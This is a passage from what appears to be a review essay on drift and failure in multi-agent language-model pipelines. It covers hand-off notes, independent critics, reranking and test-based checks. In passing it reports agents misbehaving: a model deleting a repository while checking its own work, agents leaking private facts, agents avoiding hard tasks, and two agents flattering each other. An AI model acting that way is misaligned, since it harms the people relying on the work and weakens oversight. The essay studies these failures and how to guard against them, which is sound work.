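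$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t, \qquad D^* = -\frac{a}{b}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, $a$ was 29.2 and the slope $b$ was −1.43, which puts the level $D^*$ at 20.4. For Llama-3.1-70B, $b$ was −1.05 and $D^*$ was 14.8. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slopes as a force that pulls the model back.

Random noise would give the same result. If divergence varies at random around 15 and each turn is independent of the last, the expected next value is always 15. The expected change is then $15 - D_t$, a line with a slope of −1, even though nothing is pulling the model back.

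The fits also rest on little data. The published rank correlations are consistent with exactly seven points per line, the number of turn-to-turn changes in an eight-turn conversation. With so few points, a slow rise would be easy to miss. An increase of 0.2 per turn would add 20 over a hundred turns but only 1.4 over eight turns, well below the random variation of about 4 that remained in the 70B model's fit.

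Reminders of the goal had a modest effect. In τ-bench, reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% across three models. The scores from a model that judged how well the replies fitted the customer's goal rose by 16% to 27%, for example from 2.69 to 3.42 out of 5. The similarity of the replies to the reference model's barely changed. (The paper also mentions reductions of up to 30%, but these come from a second table that doesn't agree with the main results.)

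In the rewriting task, the fitted level fell to 17.6 for the smaller Llama model but rose to 15.7 for the larger one. The smaller model's fit with reminders had a slope of −2.44. Under the recurrence, a slope below −2 means each deviation is followed by a larger one in the opposite direction, so the line doesn't describe a stable level. This slope is more likely a product of the small sample than a real effect.

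A conversation that has levelled off may still be off task. In the refund example, the chance of a wrong belief levels off at 80%, when the customer's request no longer has any influence. Two agents that keep sending each other the word "Presence" have also reached a stable state.

Whether drift accumulates probably depends on what passes from one turn to the next. An agent that writes a chatty paragraph can write a formal one next time, especially if it can still see its instructions. But a deleted ledger entry stays deleted, and the next edit can only remove more. This would explain why divergence stayed level in these short conversations while the edited documents kept getting worse.

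### A forecast from simulated workflows

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports much worse results for long runs. In 847 simulated workflows, drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions and then sped up, and the share of tasks completed successfully fell from 87.3% to 50.6%. Rath modelled the behaviour of agents based on GPT-4 and Claude rather than observing real systems, and used the simulation's parameters to set the correct answers.

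The simulation tracks a stability index with 12 components, such as answer consistency, tool choice and how often people have to step in. The index falls by 0.08 points per 50 interactions over the first 100 interactions, and by 0.19 between interactions 300 and 400. Real agents would have to be run for that long to find out whether their decline also accelerates.

Some of the reported harm would be hard to interpret even with real data. Rath finds that workflows with a low index need three times as many human interventions as workflows with a high one. But human intervention is part of the index, so grouping workflows by index produces part of this difference.

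Rath's simulation therefore doesn't contradict Dongre and colleagues, whose real conversations ended after about ten turns. A useful test would be to run real agents for several hundred turns and give them the same short task at regular intervals. Newly started agents could do the same task, to separate the effect of the conversation history from the difficulty of the task.

### How much pipeline failure is drift

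The experiments above were designed to expose drift, so they provide little evidence of how often it causes ordinary pipelines to fail. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) published the best-known count in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They read records of multi-agent runs, called *traces*, and sorted the failures into 14 types, a scheme they named MAST. An early breakdown covered 210 traces, and the October 2025 version covers 1,642.

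Task derailment, in which agents move away from the assigned task, accounts for 7.4% of the failures. Several other types overlap with drift:

| Type of failure | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Repeating steps already done | 15.7 |
| Task derailment | 7.4 |
| Losing conversation history | 2.8 |
| Restarting the conversation | 2.2 |
| Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5 |

Derailment and role failures together make up about 9%. Adding the other three types brings the total to almost 30%, but more than half of that is repetition, which isn't always a fault. For example, an agent may have good reason to rerun a test after changing a program. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same scheme to its own agents' failures, but the shares it lists are identical to those in the table, so they aren't separate confirmation.

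Neither total is a true rate of drift, because the labels describe what went wrong rather than whether behavior changed over time. An agent that ignored its role from the first message would count under "disobeying the assigned role" without having drifted. The labels can also miss drift. A debate that abandoned the right answer might count as a failure of verification, and a completed booking in which the customer's agent had changed sides might not count as a failure at all.

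The shares also depend on how developers build the pipeline. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep their information private, and concludes that lost history, restarts and repeated steps, as MAST defines them, belong to systems with a shared process. Distortion of a task's scope during delegation is a more serious problem when agents are separated this way. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers another classification based only on runs that ended with a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same problems occur in successful runs.

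The cause of a failure can be uncertain even when the failure is known. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often finished without any error signal and that model judges given the same output disagreed about what had gone wrong.

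## Which anchors work when the models are not retrained

Most of the remedies in the training experiments used an *anchor*, something that stays fixed outside the exchange and pulls the agents back to the task or to ordinary English. A pipeline developer usually can't retrain the models, which often belong to another company, but can still decide what each agent reads, which of its outputs to pass on and who checks them.

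Some anchors compare a message with something else. These can be used directly without retraining, because a program can reject or replace a bad message. Other anchors change what a model has learned, and a pipeline that doesn't retrain its models can at most imitate them.

| Anchor in training | What it did | Needs weight updates? | Counterpart with fixed models | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
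| KL penalty or reranker | Kept messages close to a frozen model's | The penalty does, the choice of a sentence doesn't | Choosing among samples | Direct |
| Fixed listener | Judged messages without adapting to the speaker | Not to judge | A checker that sees the brief but not the discussion | Direct |
| Human data | Kept pulling the speaker back to human wording | Yes | Restating the brief | Loose analogy |
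| Seeded iterated learning | Passed on regular habits and dropped recent ones | Yes | A fresh context and a short record | Loose analogy |
| Image grounding | Scored messages against a picture | Not to score | Tests, tools and databases | Direct |
| Many partners | Made private codes less useful | Yes | Varied models | None |

### Choosing among samples

The rerankers in the picture game only chose among the writing model's sentences and did not change the model itself, although the reward did train the scorer. In a pipeline, a developer can ask an agent for several drafts, score them with a test or another fixed model, and send the best one to the next step.

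This can't move an agent's messages very far from what it would ordinarily write. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the agent writes draft $x$, let $F(x)$ be the probability that a random draft scores lower than $x$, and suppose that no two drafts tie. For $x$ to win among $n$ drafts, one of them has to be $x$ and the other $n-1$ have to score lower, so the probability of sending it is

$$q(x) = n\,p(x)\,F(x)^{n-1}$$

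The KL divergence from the agent's ordinary writing is the average of $\log(q/p)$, or $\log n + (n-1)\log F(x)$, over the winning drafts. For a winning draft, $F$ behaves like the largest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of that number averages $-1/n$. The divergence is therefore

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \parallel p) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 0.64 for 4 drafts, about 2.05 for 20 and 3.62 for 100. If drafts can tie, the formula gives an upper limit.

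The first equation also shows that choosing among $n$ drafts makes no message more than $n$ times as likely, because $F$ is never above 1. Reward training has no such limit. An agent that writes gibberish once in a million drafts will send it at most 20 times in a million when it chooses each message from 20 drafts, even if a faulty scorer scores gibberish highest.

The limit applies to each choice separately, so twelve agents that each choose among 20 drafts could move the pipeline's combined output by up to 24.5. Also, $p$ is the agent's ordinary writing in its present context. If that context is full of compliments, all 20 drafts may be compliments, and the scorer can only choose the best of those.

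The evidence from conversations between fixed models is thin. Rerunning a debate round that had drifted, which amounts to taking a second draft, reduced drift by 27% when an answer key was used to detect it. In the paraphrase chains, keeping the most probable of ten drafts made the cycles stronger. Choosing among drafts is therefore only as useful as the score used to choose, and a score for fluency or probability won't keep the conversation on task.

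### A checker that reads the brief

A fixed listener was useful because it didn't learn the speaker's habits. A language model that checks an agent's work also has fixed weights, but its judgement depends on its context too. To keep the checker fixed, a developer has to give it the original task and the finished work without the discussion that produced it.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways to check a coding agent's work. The comparison used seven models and about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench (jobs on a command line) and SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software projects), with three attempts per task. In some designs, the agent was only told to check its own work. In others, a separate critic started in a fresh context, read the task, ran its own tests and sent its findings back to the agent. The table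 gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the designs. Costs are relative to no extra checking, and a range covers a group of similar designs.

| Design | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | +3.3 | +3.9 | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Reminder after each edit | +3.5 | +3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
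| Refusing the agent's first attempt to finish | +6.0 | +6.2 | 1.60–1.76 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Critic sees task and changes | +6.9 | +6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |
| Critic also sees the agent's whole record | +9.5 | +3.9 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

The critics produced the largest gains relative to their cost. In one task, an agent wrote a search pattern for log files, tested it and said it was finished. The critic then tried a line in which the date came before the internet address and found that the pattern missed it, so the agent fixed the pattern.

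Hiding the agent's record from the critic made no consistent difference to accuracy. Reading the record helped on Terminal-Bench and hurt on SWE-bench, but with about 90 runs per model in each condition, gaps of two or three points could easily be chance. On 18 visual tasks that people judged, critics did better without the record. Reading the record also made the critic 29–43% more expensive to run, so there is little reason to include it by default.

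These gains may not come from independence alone. The critic was always the same model, Qwen3.7-Plus, so the fresh context also brought a second model and extra computation. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that the fresh context matters much. Song planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and talk scripts, then compared reviewers by F1, a score that combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A model scored 27.1% when it reviewed its own work in the same conversation, 28.6% in a fresh session with only the finished work (not a significant improvement), and 23.8% in a fresh session that also included the original request.

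That result is weak evidence against the checker described here. Song matched reports to errors partly by keywords, and the records of the same-model reviews don't include the raw output, so those matches can't be checked. Most of the planted errors also seem to be faults within the text, such as a wrong fact or an inconsistency, which a reviewer can find without seeing the request. Without the request, a reviewer could miss a requirement that an agent dropped ten messages earlier, because the finished work may contain no trace of it.

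Checking can also do damage. Zhang and colleagues told models to check their own work, and one of them deleted a repository to prepare for another test. The deletion removed a part that the finished system needed, so the model failed a task that it passed without the instruction. The separate critics could run tests but had no permission to change the work.

### Restating the brief

Mixing human data into training moves a model's habits back towards human language. Restating the brief adds text to the context without changing those habits, and newer messages can outweigh that text. Neither method has a lasting effect if it is used only once.

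Goal reminders, a final recap and role statements all helped somewhat in the experiments described earlier, but the old messages stayed in the context each time. Zhang and colleagues tested reminders that told agents to check recent edits against the task, and the effects varied by model. On Terminal-Bench, the reminder in the table raised Qwen3.8-Max's accuracy by 12 points and lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's by 2.4.

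In a pipeline, a developer can give each agent the original brief along with the previous agent's output. This should help agents that pass work along more than agents that debate.

Sharing the original material can also expose confidential information. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) presents 36 office scenarios in which one agent's notes contain a private fact, such as a medical appointment, and a rule about who may know it. A single GPT-5-mini agent that read all the original material, including the rules, revealed the private fact in 20 of 48 reports. In a related test, the agent worked from a hand-off note that stated the rule explicitly and revealed the fact in 2 of 48. The two tests differ in more than the amount of text, but they suggest that developers should decide which parts of a brief each agent needs.

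### Restarting from a short record

A fresh agent given a short note carries over little of what came before, like the student in seeded iterated learning. Unlike the student, which began with a working knowledge of the language in its weights, the fresh agent knows nothing about its job except what the note contains.

A short note can therefore work against the developer, because it tends to lose rare details, which may include a requirement that somebody stated only once. When Wang and colleagues limited hand-off notes to 25 words, GPT-5-mini's notes kept nearly all the facts that the next agent needed to act (0.997 on a scale from 0 to 1). But retention of the phrases that restricted the use of those facts fell from 0.954 to 0.690.

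Replacing the agent does no harm by itself if the new one gets the full record, as Liu found with GPT-6.1 Sol. On the ten games where GPT-6 Astra's chain lost most, fresh agents even scored 0.49 points higher, out of 5, than an agent that had played every life. The difference is barely statistically significant, but it is consistent with the results from divided conversations, where a fresh start helped GPT-4o more than a recap did.

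The full record is usually too long to pass on, so the developer has to decide who writes the note and from what. Writing each note from the full record helped GPT-6.1 Sol. It recovered 82% of the chain's loss for GPT-6 Astra but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, so some models also summarize a full record poorly. If the record is gone, a longer note is the next best choice. With ordinary notes, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 1.65 at 300 characters to 2.48 at 600 and 3.83 at 1,500, but did not improve further at 3,000.

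KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, tested restarts on more realistic work. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 SWE-bench tasks and had a new agent take over the half-changed code. The new agent received the code alone or with the full log of the first agent's work, free-form notes, or notes with fixed fields for items such as changed files, test results and remaining doubts. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with the median number of logged events (actions and their results) in brackets.

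| What the new agent received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 46.4 (99) | 42.5 (49) | 34.3 (175) |
| Code and full log | 52.5 (41) | 49.2 (21) | 49.2 (73) |
| Code and free-form notes | 51.4 (53) | 44.2 (33) | 43.6 (123) |
| Code and structured notes | 50.8 (55) | 43.6 (39) | 44.8 (125) |

Notes saved all three models a lot of work, because the new agents no longer had to find out what the first one had tried. The notes helped less with solving the task, and only Devstral's gains were statistically significant. The full log did best. It made the first prompt about nine times as long as the notes did, but it usually reduced the total text the agent read, because the agent explored less afterwards.

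The solved rates overstate how well the takeovers worked, because at 61 of the 181 interruptions the code was already correct and the new agent only had to leave it working. At the 110 points where work remained, agents given only the code solved 14–24% of tasks, and the best kind of hand-off for each model raised this to 24–28%. KC and Budathoki also didn't compare the takeovers with agents that carried on without interruption, so the experiment shows how to restart an agent but not when restarting is worthwhile.

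### Structured hand-offs and wrong notes

Structured notes did no better than free-form ones in those takeovers, and a ledger format didn't help Liu's players either. Structure helps more when the writer already knows a constraint that the next agent has to follow.

Sun and colleagues described each unmet condition in their office tasks with four fields: a label that stops the action, the missing requirement, the person who can supply it, and what to do in the meantime. Adding all four fields to their 64 damaged notes cut forbidden actions from 85.2% of runs to none. When only the stop label was left out, forbidden actions occurred in 7% of runs; when any one of the other fields was left out, there were none. In another test, adding only the stop label was enough to prevent forbidden actions, but adding only the missing requirement left the rate at 73.4%. A note should therefore state what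 must not happen until the requirement is met.

Wang and colleagues tested a field that listed who was allowed to see each fact. With a correct list, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B leaked nothing in 48 reports each, and Qwen3-32B leaked in 4. A plain sentence such as "do not disclose X" worked about as well, with leaks in 1 or 2 of 48 reports for each model, so the results only partly support their conclusion that boundaries should be passed in such fields rather than in prose. The main problem was vague wording. GPT-5-mini leaked in 35 of 48 reports with a note to "use discretion", and in 6 with a request to consider not disclosing the fact.

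How well the field works depends on how accurate its lists are. When Wang and colleagues inverted the lists, the three models leaked in 44, 38 and 35 of 48 reports, exactly the same counts as in a separate test with no restriction. That match would be surprising if the runs were independent, but in tests with smaller errors, leaks also rose steadily with the error rate. With 10% of the labels wrong, both main models leaked in 4 of 48 reports, and with 30% wrong they leaked in 11 and 15. The correct lists came from the researchers' own annotations, so a developer would first need a reliable way to produce them.

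A pipeline can therefore pass along a wrong brief with its errors intact. The agents in Sun and colleagues' tests were told to treat the note as authoritative, as agents in many real systems are. In Liu's chains, GPT-6.1 Sol rarely wrote a rule incorrectly in its notes, but when it did, the next note repeated the error 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time. Liu's players could have noticed the error while playing, but an agent that formats a report can't, and a better hand-off format would only pass the error on more reliably.

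### Tests, tools and databases

Image grounding scored a message against a picture that neither translation agent could alter. The speaker had to be trained to learn from that score, but a program can also use an outside score to reject a message without retraining, as a software test does. A database can provide the same kind of check. If the booking system lists a room at $140, two agents cannot change the price to $160 by discussing it.

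Formal mathematics has the strictest tests of this kind. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of 1,000 Claude agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. An agent could tell the others that a lemma was finished, but a grader still had to accept the proof. Lean can't check whether a statement is the one people meant to prove, but here Anthropic gave the agents the 60 statements and the definitions behind them. Few office tasks come with a specification that a computer can check this completely.

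Most tests cover less. *VReAct* (2026), which proposes building checks into agents, points out that a fixed rule misses any fault it wasn't written to catch. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Kimi-K2.7-Code confirmed that a document compiled but missed the disallowed word substitutions the model had made.

Tests also help only if agents run them. Zhang and colleagues found that agents ran a recognizable check after only 6–14% of their editing turns before editing again or finishing. A test is a more reliable anchor when the pipeline runs it automatically and stops if it fails.

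### Varied models

Training with many partners discourages models from learning a private code. Fixed models aren't learning one, so this benefit doesn't transfer to them. A pipeline might still benefit from varied models because they may miss different errors.

In Song's experiment, two reviews of the same work by the same model shared about 52% of the errors that either one found. Reviews by that model and by a model from another developer shared 37–46%. Together, one review by each model found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two reviews by the original model found 64.

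This doesn't quite show that variety was responsible, because the second model in that comparison, GPT-5.4, may have been a better reviewer. On the 145 errors where the comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than self-review. Some outside reviewers also raised false alarms about features and tools that they apparently didn't recognize and assumed didn't exist.

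Using different models seems more promising for checking a text than for passing it from one model to the next. A second reviewer can find errors the first missed without removing any from the list, but a second translator can't restore what the first left out. Alternating between Llama and Mistral didn't keep the translated news stories from degrading, and alternating between four models didn't break the paraphrase cycles.

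### What developers of long-running teams report

The results above come from controlled comparisons, most of them short. Companies have run agent teams for much longer, but their accounts mostly describe what they ended up doing and don't measure how much each choice helped.

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes hundreds of agents at Cursor, a coding tool company. The agents first had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which they locked while writing. They held the locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents worked at the speed of two or three. Replacing the locks made the system more robust, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes for long periods.

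Cursor next gave the agents separate roles. Planners created tasks, workers completed them without coordinating with each other, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Every new cycle started fresh. With this arrangement the agents worked on a web browser for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Lin reports that the system still needed periodic fresh starts to combat "drift and tunnel vision". Cursor also tried adding an agent that combined the other agents' work and controlled its quality, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented. The company kept the division of labour in a later system. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, a lone agent has to track both the overall goal and the current task, while planners and workers each need only a small context.

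The Fermat project used a shared database instead of a shared file. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, who used the database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record what they had finished. In Anthropic's earlier work on the theorem, agents lost track of the project's state until they moved to a platform with a shared map of what remained to be proved. The lead agent in the later project also received 19 automatic reminders of the time left, each with encouragement to keep going.

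The new team finished in 28.7 hours, compared with 11 days for the earlier project, and wrote a third as many tokens. But it also had a newer model, far more agents and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof, so we can't tell from these figures what the database or the reminders contributed.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly reports that agents work together efficiently when each can treat the others as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy.

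A hierarchy isn't enough by itself, since Claudius and its chief executive had one and still spent nights praising each other. The coding and mathematics teams also had compilers, tests or a proof checker, and most of their agents had little reason to chat. None of these accounts separates the effect of the hierarchy from that of the checks. Running the same team without one or the other would do so, but it would be expensive at this scale.

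### Ten requirements and twelve hand-offs

To see how much these choices could matter, suppose a brief contains ten requirements and the work goes through twelve hand-offs, each with a 0.97 probability of preserving any given requirement.

Consider the case where a task with ten requirements passes through twelve agents, each with a 3% chance of dropping any given requirement. If each agent sees only the previous agent's output, the expected number of requirements left at the end is $10 \times 0.97^{12}$, or about 6.9. If every agent also reads the original task, it can restore what earlier agents dropped, so only the last agent's omissions count and the expected number is 9.7. If agents see only the previous output but a final check against the original restores 80% of the 3.1 lost requirements, the expected number is about 9.4.

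| Arrangement | Requirements that survive | Chance that all ten survive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Relay alone | 6.9 | 3 |
| Relay with a final check | 9.4 | 53 |
| Every agent reads the original | 9.7 | 74 |
| Both | 9.9 | 94 |

The last column matters more if missing one requirement makes the work useless. Even when each hand-off keeps 97% of the requirements, the relay alone delivers a complete result only about once in 39 attempts.

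The calculation assumes that each requirement has the same chance of surviving every hand-off, regardless of what happened earlier or what happens to the others. Real losses may come in clusters, as they did in the edited documents. If each hand-off instead had a 3% chance of losing all ten requirements at once, the relay would still keep 6.9 on average, but all ten would survive 69% of the time. Some requirements can also be easier to lose than others. If five were never lost and the other five each had a 94% chance of surviving each hand-off, the average loss at the first hand-off would be the same, but 7.4 would survive the relay on average.

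The figure of 9.7 is also optimistic because it depends on an agent that reads the original restoring whatever the previous draft left out. An agent may instead trust the draft, especially if its instructions are only to polish or translate it. A final checker that often raises false alarms can also cause an agent to change work that was right. The 80% is an assumption too, and none of the studies above measured that rate for a chain of this length.

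None of these arrangements helps if the brief is wrong. If one of the ten requirements is a mistake, such as the wrong closing date for a bridge, it reaches the final version 69% of the time in the relay alone and 97% of the time when every agent reads the original brief. A final check against the same brief would restore the wrong date if an agent had left it out.
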